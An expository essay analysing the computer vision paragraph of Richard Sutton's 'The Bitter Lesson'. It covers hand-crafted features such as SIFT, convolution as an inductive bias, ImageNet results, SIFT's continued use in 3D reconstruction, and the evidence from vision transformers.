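# The computer vision example in Richard Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson"

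## What Sutton wrote about computer vision

The computer scientist Richard Sutton published *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay of roughly a thousand words, on his website on March 13, 2019. He argues that, over the history of artificial intelligence, methods that make good use of growing computing power have beaten methods that rely on what people know about the problem. His four examples are chess, the board game Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Computer vision is the field concerned with getting information out of images, and Sutton's example from it is four sentences long.

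Sutton's own field is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act better from a reward signal. He and Andrew Barto won the 2024 Turing Award for laying the field's foundations (ACM, 2025). Sutton is a professor at the University of Alberta, and he wrote the essay while also working at the AI company DeepMind, where he worked from 2017 to 2023.

In July 2026 Sutton left the startup Keen Technologies to found a company called Oak Lab. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, quotes the announcement, in which Sutton calls current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient". (Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers.) His vision example compares deep networks with the methods that came before them, so it shouldn't be read as praise for deep learning as it stands. He still holds the essay's general argument and restated it in a conference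 talk that month, as reported in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (胡, 2026).

### The argument of the essay

Sutton's argument starts from the exponential fall in the cost of a unit of computation. He treats Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, as one case of this trend. He thinks most researchers work as though the computing power available to them were fixed. If it were, building human knowledge of the subject into a program would be one of the only ways to improve the program. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and the methods that can use it overtake the others.

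Sutton grants that building in human knowledge and relying on more computation need not conflict in principle. In practice, he says, time spent on one is time not spent on the other, and researchers become attached to the approach they have invested in. He adds that built-in knowledge tends to complicate a method and make it less able to benefit from more computation.

He then sums up the history in four observations. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems. This always helps in the short term, and researchers find it satisfying. In the long run, progress from built-in knowledge levels off, and that knowledge can even hold back further progress. Breakthroughs eventually come from the opposite approach, scaling up computation through search and learning. Search means trying out many possibilities, such as sequences of chess moves. Learning means using data or experience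 to adjust the numbers inside a program. Sutton singles out these two methods because they seem to him able to use more computation without limit.

Sutton ends the essay by arguing that the contents of minds are too complex to capture in simple ways of thinking about "space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries". He advises researchers to build in only the methods that can discover such things. Space and symmetry both matter a good deal in vision.

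### The four sentences on vision

Sutton opens by asserting that vision followed "a similar pattern" to his other examples. That phrase is the only part of the paragraph that concerns the amount of computation or data. He describes massive search on special hardware for chess, and more computation and huge training sets for speech, but for vision the reader has to infer the link between computation and success from the other examples.

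The vision paragraph is also the shortest of the four, at 52 words against 114 for chess, the next shortest. It gives no dates or figures and names no particular systems, while the chess paragraph mentions a year and a defeated world champion, and the speech paragraph mentions a decade, a competition and a named statistical method. Sutton has not expanded it since at least February 2022, when a printout of *The Bitter Lesson* had the same four sentences as the current page.

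In his second sentence, Sutton claims that early methods assumed that seeing consists of searching for edges or generalized cylinders, or that SIFT features are the right terms for describing an image. Edges, generalized cylinders and SIFT features are quite different from one another.

An edge is a place in an image where brightness changes sharply, such as the outline of a dark cup on a white table. An edge detector is a formula that compares neighbouring pixels and gives a large number where they differ.

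A generalized cylinder is a solid made by sweeping a flat shape along an axis, with a rule for how the shape changes along the way. Sweeping a disc along a straight line gives an ordinary cylinder, and shrinking the disc steadily as it moves gives a cone. The bibliography *Generalized Cylinders, Medial Axis Descriptions* lists a December 1971 paper on the idea by Thomas Binford. In *Computer Description of Curved Objects*, Agin and Binford (1973) scanned curved objects with a laser and a TV camera to get three-dimensional measurements, split each object into parts, and described each part by an axis and a circular cross section that could vary along it.

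SIFT, the scale-invariant feature transform, finds small, distinctive patches of an image and describes each by the directions in which brightness changes. These descriptions stay about the same when the image is resized or rotated. In *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints*, Lowe (2004) presented SIFT as a way to match different views of the same object or scene.

"Early methods" therefore covers more than thirty years of work. The criticism that researchers built in their own picture of the world fits generalized cylinders best, since those are a theory of what objects are made of. It fits SIFT less well, because SIFT is mainly a way of finding the same patch again in another image. In all three cases, a person wrote the formula. Such a measurement is usually called a hand-crafted feature, to distinguish it from a learned feature, whose formula comes from training on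 data.

The third sentence is "But today all this is discarded." This could mean that nobody uses the older methods for anything, which is a very broad claim about a large field. It could also mean that the best systems for recognizing what is in a picture no longer use them. The ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest in sorting photographs, can help to test that narrower claim. Or it could mean that the ideas behind the methods have been abandoned. Sutton's next sentence is evidence against this last reading. He writes that modern networks "use only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances", and that they perform much better, but invariance was also the point of SIFT, the scale-invariant feature transform.

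### What a convolution is, and what it assumes

A grey image of 32×32 pixels consists of 1,024 numbers. If a fully connected layer of a network turns it into another 32×32 grid, each of the 1,024 outputs is a weighted sum of all 1,024 pixels, with its own set of weights. The layer therefore has 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 weights, and the network has to learn all of them in training.

A convolution uses a small grid of weights called a filter. A 3×3 filter, for example, has nine weights. The convolution multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it in one patch of the image, adds the nine products, and writes the sum in the output at the position of the patch's centre. It then moves the filter by one pixel and repeats the calculation with the same nine weights, until the filter has covered the image.

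If the filter has −1 in each cell of its left column, 0 in the middle column and 1 in the right, it is a simple edge detector. The sum is 0 on an evenly grey patch, and 3 where black pixels (value 0) on the left meet white pixels (value 1) on the right. A person can write those nine numbers by hand, or a convolutional network can learn its own nine in training, but the operation is the same. Trained networks still detect edges. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) gives edges and bright spots as examples of what convolutional layers respond to. In the case of edges, then, researchers discarded only the hand-written formula.

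The drop from 1,048,576 weights to nine takes two steps, which the textbook chapter *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions* derives. First, require that a weight depend only on how far apart the pixel and the output are, and not on where in the image they sit. On a 32×32 grid the offset runs from −31 to 31 in each direction, which leaves 63 × 63 = 3,969 weights. Second, set every weight to zero unless the pixel is the output's own position or one of its eight neighbours. Nine remain. (These counts leave out the constant that a layer usually adds to each sum.)

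| Layer | 32×32 image | 1,000×1,000 image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every pixel to every output | 1,048,576 | 1,000,000,000,000 |
| Same weights at every position | 3,969 | about 4,000,000 |
| Same weights, 3×3 window only | 9 | 9 |

The comparison slightly favours convolution, because nine weights detect only one pattern. Real layers use many filters side by side. With 64 filters, a convolutional layer needs 576 weights for the grey image, while a fully connected layer with 64 output grids would need about 67 million.

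Each step is an assumption about images. The first is called translation equivariance, which means that when the input shifts, the output shifts in the same way. If *T* is a shift, *X* an image and *f* the layer, then *f*(*TX*) = *T f*(*X*). Invariance is the stronger condition that the output does not change at all, *f*(*TX*) = *f*(*X*). An edge map should be equivariant, because the edges move with the picture, while the answer to "is there a cat in this photograph?" should be invariant. Networks get partly from equivariance to invariance by pooling, which replaces a group of neighbouring outputs with a single value, such as their maximum, so that small shifts make less difference.

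The second assumption is locality, which means that nearby pixels are more closely related than distant ones. Weiler proves in *Convolutional networks & translation equivariance* that a linear layer with translation equivariance has to be a convolution, but notes that locality is a separate design choice. In the 32×32 example, translation equivariance cuts the number of weights by a factor of about 264, and locality cuts it by a further factor of 441. Sutton's sentence does not mention locality, though most people who say "convolution" in this context mean the local kind.

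Sutton also doesn't say which invariances he means. Shifts are the obvious candidate, though the field often uses "invariance" loosely where "equivariance" would be exact. For instance, *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) lists spatial translation as the invariance of a convolutional layer. If Sutton used the word the same way, his two ingredients, convolution and invariance, overlap heavily. The property is also only approximate in practice. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Kayhan, 2020) showed that border effects let convolutional layers detect absolute position, even far from the image border.

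Assumptions like these are a form of inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learning system favor some solutions over others before it is given any data. Gordon and desJardins quote Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition, "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. Every learning system needs some bias, because many different rules will fit the same examples.

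Convolution relies on neighbouring pixels being related. If the pixels of every photograph in a collection were shuffled in the same way, a fully connected network would learn just as well as before, because it makes no use of which pixels are neighbours. A 3×3 filter would now combine nine pixels from unrelated parts of the scene, so a convolutional network would still have fewer weights but would lose most of what it needs. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) makes the general point that a bias that agrees with reality lets a model learn from fewer examples, while one that doesn't may leave the model struggling even to fit its training data. Ordinary photographs agree with convolution's bias quite well, since a whisker looks much the same anywhere in the frame.

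In principle, the layer with 1,048,576 weights can represent any convolution, because training could set most of its weights to zero and the rest to repeating values. According to *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), training is very unlikely to find such a solution unless someone enforces the constraint. So a person made a choice about space and symmetry, two of the things that Sutton, at the end of his essay, advises researchers not to build in. This is why his word "only" is open to objection. The roboticist Brooks makes the same objection more generally in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that human ingenuity has moved to other parts of the work and has to be counted there too.

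### How retellings change the claim

People often meet the vision example second-hand, and the versions in circulation differ from what Sutton wrote.

In one common retelling, the older methods were meant to approximate human vision, and convolutional networks make far fewer assumptions about how seeing works. The first claim is not in Sutton's vision paragraph. He does write that researchers built systems to work the way they thought "their own minds worked", but at the end of the speech paragraph, about speech and the games. He returns to the idea after the vision example, as a lesson for the whole field, so the retelling is a fair guess at what he thought.

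It is weaker as history. The abstract of Lowe's first SIFT paper, *Object Recognition from Local Scale-Invariant Features*, does compare the features with neurons that primates use to recognize objects, but Agin and Binford's laser scanner resembles nothing in the eye. Convolutional networks also drew heavily on research on the visual cortex, so resemblance to biology does not distinguish the methods that lost from those that won.

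The second half, about far fewer assumptions, is milder than the original and easier to defend, because "fewer" allows any number of assumptions to remain, while Sutton's "only" implies a complete list. But Sutton does name convolution as something the networks use, and a reader who hears just that the assumptions are fewer may not realize that convolution is one of them.

Popular summaries go further than Sutton. *The Bitter Lesson, Explained* says convolutional networks "learned their own features from scratch", and a web summary also titled *The Bitter Lesson* says they learn features "from raw pixels". Sutton's vision paragraph uses neither phrase and does not mention learning features. "From raw pixels" accurately describes the input. "From scratch" is accurate for the numbers inside the filters, which are learned in training, but not for the filters' structure, because the designer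 fixes the window and the sharing of weights before training.

The retellings also change the list of discarded methods. Both of these summaries drop edges and generalized cylinders, keep SIFT, and add HOG (histograms of oriented gradients, another hand-crafted feature), which Sutton does not name. The more scholarly *Learning the Bitter Lesson* (Yousefi and Collins, 2024) adds both HOG and Haar cascades, a hand-crafted method for detecting objects, and states that learning from raw image data made hand-engineered features unnecessary. These substitutions turn the example into an account of how one generation of recognition systems was replaced by the next. That account is much easier to check than Sutton's but narrower, since his reaches back to the early 1970s.

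## The case for the story: learned networks overtook SIFT-based systems

Networks with learned features and systems built on SIFT competed on the same photographs in the early 2010s, so published results can be used to test the narrower account, in which the networks replaced the SIFT systems. The SIFT systems that lost already learned a good deal from training data.

### A recognition system around 2010

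Lowe's method starts by finding points that are likely to be found again in another picture of the same thing. It blurs the image by a series of increasing amounts and subtracts neighbouring copies, which leaves strong values at spots about the same size as the blur. A pixel becomes a candidate if its value is higher, or lower, than those of all 26 neighbours: eight in its own difference image and nine in each of the two at adjacent scales. SIFT then drops candidates that have low contrast or lie along an edge, because noise could easily shift the latter along it. In Lowe's example image, 536 of 832 candidates remain.

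Next, SIFT assigns each point an orientation. It sorts the directions of brightness change around the point into 36 bins of 10 degrees and uses the fullest bin as the reference direction. It measures all later directions relative to this one, so rotating the image makes little difference.

Finally, SIFT divides the area around the point into a 4×4 grid of cells. In each cell it adds up the strength of the brightness changes in each of eight directions, which gives 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers. It then scales these to a fixed overall length, which cancels changes in contrast. A brightness change can move by up to four sample positions and still count towards the same cell. Pooling gives a convolutional network a similar tolerance. Lowe chose the grid size by experiment, matching points against a database of 40,000, so even this hand-crafted feature had some settings that were based on data.

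SIFT describes one patch at a time, but a system that names what is in a photograph needs a single description of the whole image. Researchers usually skipped the search for stable points and computed SIFT descriptions on a dense grid, then combined them in one of two ways.

The simpler way uses visual words. The system clusters descriptions from the training images into, say, 4,000 groups and counts how many of an image's patches fall into each group, as one might describe a text by its word counts. A Fisher vector keeps more detail. In *Return of the Devil in the Details*, Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues (2014) tested a version that compresses each SIFT description from 128 numbers to 80 and fits 256 overlapping clusters to the training data. For each cluster, it uses two sets of 80 numbers to record how the image's patches differ from the cluster's centre, giving 2 × 256 × 80 = 40,960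 numbers in total.

The last stage is a classifier, typically a support vector machine (SVM), which learns from labelled images how to weigh these numbers. These systems therefore learn the compression, the clusters and the classifier from training data, but a person wrote the formula for the first stage. The networks that beat them also learned that first stage from data.

### The 2012 ImageNet challenge

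The ImageNet challenge gave every team the same training set of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Its main score was top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label is not among a system's five best guesses. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2014), the 2010 winner used SIFT with another hand-crafted feature, and the 2011 winner used Fisher vectors. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that no deep network entered in 2010 or 2011, and only one entered in 2012.

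That entry was the network now known as AlexNet, described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012). It has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, with 60 million parameters (adjustable numbers). Its input is the image's pixel values, changed only by resizing, cropping and subtracting an average. Training took five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics processors (GPUs), chips made for video games that can also do the arithmetic needed for training quickly.

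AlexNet won with a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, which averaged several classifiers trained on Fisher vectors. The usual comparison of these two figures slightly overstates the gap between the methods, because AlexNet's 15.3% came from averaging seven networks, two of which had first trained on the whole ImageNet collection of about 15 million images. Averaging five networks trained only on the challenge's images gave an error of 16.4%, and a single network gave 18.2%, so the gap is about eight to ten percentage points rather than eleven.

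The three researchers also ran a network on the 2010 test images, where its error rate was 17.0%, compared with 25.7% for the best published Fisher-vector system. By 2013 most entries in the contest used convolutional networks, and by 2014 almost all did.

| Year | Winner | Features | Top-5 error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | NEC | SIFT and another hand-crafted feature | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE | Fisher vectors | 25.8% |
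| 2012 | AlexNet | Learned | 16.4% (15.3% with extra data) |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Learned | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | Learned | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | Learned | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | Learned | 2.25% |

The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which gives the last two results, puts a trained human's error on the same task at about 5%.

The AlexNet paper links its results to computation, which Sutton's paragraph on vision does not do. Memory and training time were the main limits on the network's size, and Krizhevsky and colleagues expected better results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available". Later winners' results supported this expectation, though they also used new designs. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint, Krizhevsky and colleagues argue that careful hand-engineering scales less well than a general-purpose learning procedure,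 which is very close to what Sutton wrote two years later. However, the original paper also recommends convolutional networks because they bring prior knowledge to a task that even ImageNet is too small to specify, and this fits his essay less well.

### Did the features make the difference?

A contest entry differs from its rivals in many ways. AlexNet, for example, also trained on shifted and mirrored copies of each photograph, which a SIFT-based system could also use.

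Chatfield and colleagues checked this on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of about 10,000 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. They gave Fisher vectors and network features the same type of classifier and the same extra copies. The copies helped both by about three points, so part of AlexNet's advantage was available to the older methods. But most of the gap remained. The best Fisher vectors reached a mean average precision of 68.0, and a comparable network reached 79.9. This score runs from 0 to 100 and is high when a system ranks the images that contain an object above those that don't. Adding Fisher vectors to the features of a slightly better network raised the score only from 80.10 to 80.14. For this task, the SIFT-based description seems to have held almost nothing useful that the network's features lacked.

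A second comparison comes from object detection, in which a system must also draw a box around each object. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues presented R-CNN in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013). R-CNN takes about 2,000 regions of an image that might contain an object, computes features for each with a convolutional network, and classifies them with SVMs. An earlier system proposed regions in the same way but described them with visual words made from SIFT and its colour variants. On PASCAL VOC 2010 the earlier system scored 35.1% and R-CNN scored 50.2%, even though the earlier system had the more flexible type of classifier. Adding a step that adjusts the boxes afterwards raised R-CNN's score to 53.7%.

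Neither experiment completely isolates the effect of the features, because both networks had first trained on the 1.2 million labelled ImageNet photographs and the SIFT-based systems had not. I don't think this weakens Sutton's case much, since part of his claim is that learning can use more data. More photographs can improve the clusters and the classifier in a SIFT-based system, but they don't change the SIFT formula. The network also won the ImageNet challenge, where both sides had the same training set.

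Learned features alone were not enough, though. Girshick and colleagues list two earlier detectors that added learned features to HOG, the hand-crafted relative of SIFT, or replaced HOG with them. One of the two had learned a dictionary of only 100 small patches. On PASCAL VOC 2007 they scored 29.1% and 34.3%, while a well-tuned detector with plain HOG scored 33.7%. R-CNN scored 54.2% using a deep network trained on a great deal of data, which fits Sutton's argument better than it fits the simpler claim that learned features beat hand-crafted ones.

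The older methods also lasted a little longer in detection than in classification. The winner of ImageNet's 2013 detection contest still relied on densely sampled colour descriptors and used a convolutional network only to rescore the results. It scored 22.6%, and R-CNN later scored 31.4% on the same test.

### Convolutional networks came before SIFT

Convolutional networks were invented before SIFT, although Sutton's contrast between "early methods" and modern networks suggests that they came later. Kunihiko Fukushima published the neocognitron, a layered network designed to tolerate shifts in its input, in 1980. It had no method for learning from labelled examples. Yann LeCun and colleagues added one in 1989, when they trained a convolutional network to read handwritten zip codes. Lowe published the first version of SIFT in 1999.

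Researchers used convolutional networks heavily in the 1990s and then largely dropped them as SVMs became popular. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* quotes LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, three pioneers of deep learning, as saying that mainstream vision research had "largely forsaken" these networks until 2012. The field mostly set learned features aside in favour of hand-crafted ones and later came back to them, which doesn't fit a simple story of old methods giving way to new. But it fits Sutton's broader argument quite well. He says that built-in knowledge helps in the short term, and with the data and computers of 2000 it apparently did.

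Krizhevsky and colleagues say in the reprint that deep networks had lacked labelled data and computation. Until shortly before 2012, labelled image collections typically held tens of thousands of pictures. ImageNet's makers gathered millions from the web and paid people online to label them. In the reprint's epilogue, Krizhevsky and colleagues call this dataset the essential missing ingredient and give "much of the credit" to those who had spent years developing convolutional networks.

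Even 1.2 million images were not obviously enough to set AlexNet's 60 million parameters. Choosing one of 1,000 labels gives about 10 bits of information, so the training labels carried roughly 12 million bits in total. A network with so many more parameters than bits of label information can easily memorize its examples and do badly on new ones. The shifted and mirrored copies helped prevent this, as did dropout, a then-recent technique that switches off a random half of the units in certain layers at each training step. To speed up training, AlexNet used units that output max(0, *x*), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In a small test, a network of such units reached a given training error six times faster than one with the traditional S-shaped function. People had to find these methods, so cheaper computation alone would not have been enough.

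In *The Better Lesson?*, the mathematician and computer scientist Bastian Rieck (2026) uses this history to question how much guidance the bitter lesson offers in advance. He argues that a reviewer in the 1980s could have extrapolated Moore's law but could not have known that GPUs would arrive and suit these networks so well. By the standards reviewers apply now, LeCun's early work did not scale. Rieck therefore separates practical scalability, on the hardware of the day, from theoretical scalability, which is much harder to judge, and treats the bitter lesson as something people see in hindsight.

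Rieck has a stake in this argument, since he works on geometric and topological methods that referees sometimes reject for not scaling. I still find it convincing, and it applies to data as well as hardware, because nobody in 1989 could have counted on millions of photographs on the web and a cheap way to label them. The argument is weaker against Sutton's historical claim, which requires only that the scalable method won in the end. Ordinary growth in computing power might also have produced the same result without GPUs, only later.

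### Were the older methods discarded?

AlexNet, like other trained networks, still detects edges. After training, many of the 96 filters in its first layer responded to brightness changes in a particular direction, and others responded to blobs of colour.

SIFT is also quite close to a convolutional network. In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014), Mahendran and Vedaldi rebuilt HOG and the dense version of SIFT from network layers with fixed weights. Small filters measure brightness changes in eight directions, a threshold keeps the relevant ones, further filters add them up over the 4×4 cells, and a normalizing layer rescales the result. The output was numerically indistinguishable from the standard software's.

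Copying SIFT exactly in a network required some non-standard parts, because ordinary layers only approximate the way SIFT sorts directions into bins. The equivalence also covers only the description of a patch, not the whole of Lowe's method, because dense SIFT leaves out the search for stable points across scales. Even so, SIFT and AlexNet's early layers do the same kind of calculation. The differences are that AlexNet learns its weights, has much richer filters, and has many more layers on top.

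Fisher vectors were also reused in learned networks. *Discriminative convolutional Fisher vector network for action recognition* (2017) turned each step of a Fisher-vector system into a trainable layer and replaced the fully connected layers at the top of standard networks with these new layers. The resulting networks needed far fewer parameters and performed as well as similar designs or better.

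### SIFT in 3D reconstruction

Outside recognition, people still use SIFT itself. Structure-from-motion software uses photographs of a scene to work out the position of each camera and the scene's three-dimensional shape. It must find the same physical point in several photographs, which is what Lowe designed SIFT to do. Pan, Schönberger and Pollefeys (2026) write in *Global Structure-from-Motion Meets Feedforward Reconstruction* that SIFT "remains the standard choice" for this step. Schönberger wrote COLMAP, a widely used structure-from-motion program.

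Two kinds of learned system now compete with COLMAP. One keeps the overall procedure but replaces SIFT with learned features such as SuperPoint, and the matching step with a network such as LightGlue. The other, which includes the VGGT models, uses a single large network to compute camera positions and 3D structure directly from the photographs. *Benchmarking Efficient & Effective Camera Pose Estimation Strategies for Novel View Synthesis* (Meza, Oswald and Sattler, 2026) compared them on 25 scenes with precisely known camera positions. The percentages below are the shares of photographs for which a system estimated the camera's direction and position to within the stated limits.

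| System | Within 1° and 5 cm | Within 5° and 10 cm | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard COLMAP (SIFT) | 77.4% | 83.1% | 88 s |
| COLMAP with SuperPoint and LightGlue | 57.7% | 73.2% | 199 s |
| VGGT | 10.8% | 44.3% | 2 s |
| VGGT-Ω | 55.5% | 84.6% | 2 s |

Standard COLMAP is clearly the most accurate of these at the strict limit, but part of its lead must come from parts of the program other than SIFT. Meza and colleagues put SIFT into the same matching pipeline as the learned features and used the results to render new views of a scene. SIFT did worse than the best of the learned features, although it beat some others.

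These were also fairly easy scenes, with steady light and plenty of overlap between photographs. Pan and colleagues find that the single-network models do better where surfaces have little texture or the pictures barely overlap, and that the classical programs are more accurate in ordinary conditions and can handle far more images. Results are also mixed on *ORBIT++* (2026), a benchmark made from 360-degree video. COLMAP failed completely on some clips. VGGT-Long, a version of VGGT for long videos, had a slightly lower average error than COLMAP but failed the strictest accuracy test 94.7% of the time.

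Someone who agrees with Sutton could reply that the learned models are catching up, and the step from VGGT to VGGT-Ω is large. If they overtake COLMAP, they will have had some help from classical software, because their training data typically include 3D models it produced. For now the most promising systems combine learned and classical methods. Pan and colleagues' program uses a network to reconstruct small groups of photographs, then refines the whole reconstruction with both SIFT points and points from the network. It had the best average ranking across their five datasets. "All this is discarded" is thus a fair description of what happened to SIFT in image recognition, but it is still wrong for 3D reconstruction in 2026.

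## The reply that convolution is itself human knowledge

The networks that replaced SIFT in image recognition depended on convolution, which people designed. Within weeks of the essay's publication, several researchers cited this as an objection to Sutton's argument.

Shimon Whiteson, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, objected in March 2019 to the word "only" in Sutton's sentence on modern networks. He argued that the word obscures an arbitrary distinction between the knowledge Sutton rejects and the knowledge he accepts. Whiteson thinks the real question is which knowledge to build in.

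Brooks replied the same month. He writes that human designers gave convolutional networks a front end that handles objects appearing anywhere in the frame. Making a network learn this too would be "pedantic to the extreme" and would raise the computational cost of learning by "many orders of magnitude". He also thinks these networks have too little knowledge built in. For example, a network trained for driving mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person would not make this mistake, because people know that stop signs are red and can judge an object's colour under different lighting. Using bigger training sets to fix such mistakes would, in his view, still be building in knowledge, because people have to make those sets and put what they want the system to learn into the labels.

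Brooks's early vision system ACRONYM modelled objects as generalized cylinders, one of the methods on Sutton's list. A user described objects in a modelling language, a set of rules predicted how they would look from a given viewpoint, and a matcher searched the image for them (Brooks, Greiner and Binford, 1979, *The ACRONYM Model-Based Vision System*). In his reply to Sutton, Brooks doesn't mention ACRONYM or defend its approach.

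Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam and Qualcomm, emphasized data in his April 2019 reply, arguing that a network needs little human knowledge when it has plenty of data but must rely on that knowledge when it has too little. He discussed the relative importance of models, data and computation again a month later on a podcast, *Gauge Equivariant CNNs, Generative Models, and the Future of AI* (Charrington, 2019). If Welling is right, the benefit of convolution should shrink as training sets grow, which experiments can test.

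### Is convolution general enough to be an exception?

Convolution also goes against Sutton's own closing advice, because it builds in a spatial symmetry.

The best defence is that convolution is a very general assumption. *Bitter Lessons in Chemistry* (2023) mentions a version of this argument, in which using a symmetry, as convolutional networks do with shifts, isn't really using knowledge of the subject. Convolution also works on sound, where the same noise can occur at any moment, and it doesn't encode what a cat or a cup looks like. It also benefits from more computation, since a designer can add filters and layers. *Reflections On The Bitter Lesson* (2020) goes further, arguing that most advances came from inventing structures that can use more computation. It argues, for example, that no amount of computing power available in 2020 would have let a plain 1990s-style network classify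 ImageNet.

This defence distinguishes convolution well from ACRONYM, which needed somebody to describe each kind of object, whereas convolution needs no change to go from ten categories to 1,000. It distinguishes convolution much less well from SIFT, which also contains no description of what objects look like and also applies to any photograph. SIFT fixes the whole formula, while convolution fixes only which pixels a filter combines and where it reuses its weights. That is a difference of degree, as Whiteson's objection implies. Sutton could accept this and still say that less built-in knowledge is better, in which case removing convolution should eventually help.

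### Learning local connections from data

Neyshabur (2020), in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, separated the two assumptions in convolution, local connections and shared weights. His first network had one convolutional layer with 9×9 filters and two fully connected layers. The second kept the 9×9 windows but gave each position its own weights. The third connected every input pixel to every unit of the first layer. He trained all three on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 colour images in ten categories.

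| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- |
| Convolutional | 87.05% |
| Small windows, no shared weights | 85.86% |
| Fully connected | 78.63% |
| Fully connected, trained with β-LASSO | 85.19% |

Removing shared weights lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, and removing the small windows as well lowered it by another 7.2. Most of the benefit of convolution in this network therefore came from the small windows. In a deeper network, removing shared weights lowered accuracy by 3.7 points.

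The last row shows Neyshabur's attempt to learn locality from data. At each training step his algorithm, β-LASSO, pulls every weight slightly towards zero, then deletes any weight that falls below a threshold. Nothing in this procedure refers to images, and it would work equally well if someone shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way. Yet the surviving weights formed small local windows, much like those a designer would have chosen. The network's accuracy was about what the best convolutional networks had reached in 2013, seven years before Neyshabur's paper. He left learning shared weights for future work.

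A later result partly achieved that. *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (2022) shows that fully connected networks can develop convolutional structure without a special algorithm. The data must contain local patterns, such as sharp edges, that correlations between pairs of pixels don't fully describe.

### Vision transformers

The more influential test was *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), which applied the transformer, a network designed for text, to images with as few changes as possible. Its vision transformer cuts a 224×224 image into 196 patches of 16×16 pixels. It turns each patch into a list of numbers using the same learned formula, then adds a learned code for the patch's position.

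The patches then exchange information through attention. The network computes a query *q*ᵢ, a key *k*ᵢ and a value *v*ᵢ from each patch *i*, each a list of *D* numbers. Patch *i* receives a weighted average of all the values, with the weight on patch *j* proportional to exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ/√*D*). This formula does not include the distance between patches, so a patch can draw on the opposite corner of the image as easily as on its neighbour.

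Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared these transformers with ResNets, the convolutional design that won the 2015 ImageNet challenge. When trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, the transformers scored a few percentage points below ResNets of similar size. In a separate comparison, they trained a transformer and a ResNet that needed similar computation on parts of a larger collection. The transformer did much worse with 9 million images, but better with 90 million or more. After training on all 303 million, the largest transformer reached 88.55% on ImageNet, against 87.54% for the best ResNet, and used about a quarter as much computation in training. These percentages count only a system's first guess, unlike the challenge's top-5 scores. Across a range of sizes, transformers needed two to four times less computation than ResNets for the same performance.

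Dosovitskiy and colleagues conclude that "large scale training trumps inductive bias", and their results fit Welling's view very well. The transformers also learned some of what convolution assumes. Nearby patches ended up with similar position codes. Each layer runs several attention calculations in parallel. In the early layers, some of these drew mostly on nearby patches, while others already drew on most of the image.

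However, ResNets were five years old by then. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) updated the ResNet design step by step, borrowing features from transformers but not attention, and the resulting ConvNeXt networks competed well with transformers. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues trained a convolutional network called NFNet on about 4 billion labelled images, with the kind of compute budget previously used only for transformers, and then fine-tuned it on ImageNet.

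| Network | Type | ImageNet accuracy | Training cost (thousand TPU-v4 core hours) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 90.3% | 110 |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 90.2% | about 120 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 90.3% | about 130 |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 90.45% | about 280 |

A further change to the last stage of training brought NFNet to 90.4%. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the transformer accuracies come from other papers, the transformers trained on about 3 billion images, and Smith and colleagues estimated the transformers' training compute. Still, the differences are tiny. The best model in *CoAtNet* (2021), which combines convolution and attention, had already reached 90.88%.

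Smith and colleagues write that their result "reinforces the bitter lesson", because computation and data mattered more than the choice between two sensible designs. That is a fair reading, but the result also contradicts part of the essay. Sutton says that the gains from built-in knowledge level off and that such knowledge can hold back progress, but neither had happened with convolution at 4 billion images. The transformers worked without convolution, however, so it is less essential than Brooks suggested.

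### Removing the patches

Cutting an image into patches is itself an assumption about space, because it treats the 256 pixels of a patch as belonging together. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (Nguyen, Assran and colleagues, 2024) removed this assumption by making every pixel a separate item with a learned position code, so the network starts with no information about which pixels are neighbours. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 categories, a small transformer scored 86.4% with single pixels and 83.7% with 2×2 patches. On ImageNet pictures at reduced resolution, a large one improved from 75.6% to 76.9%.

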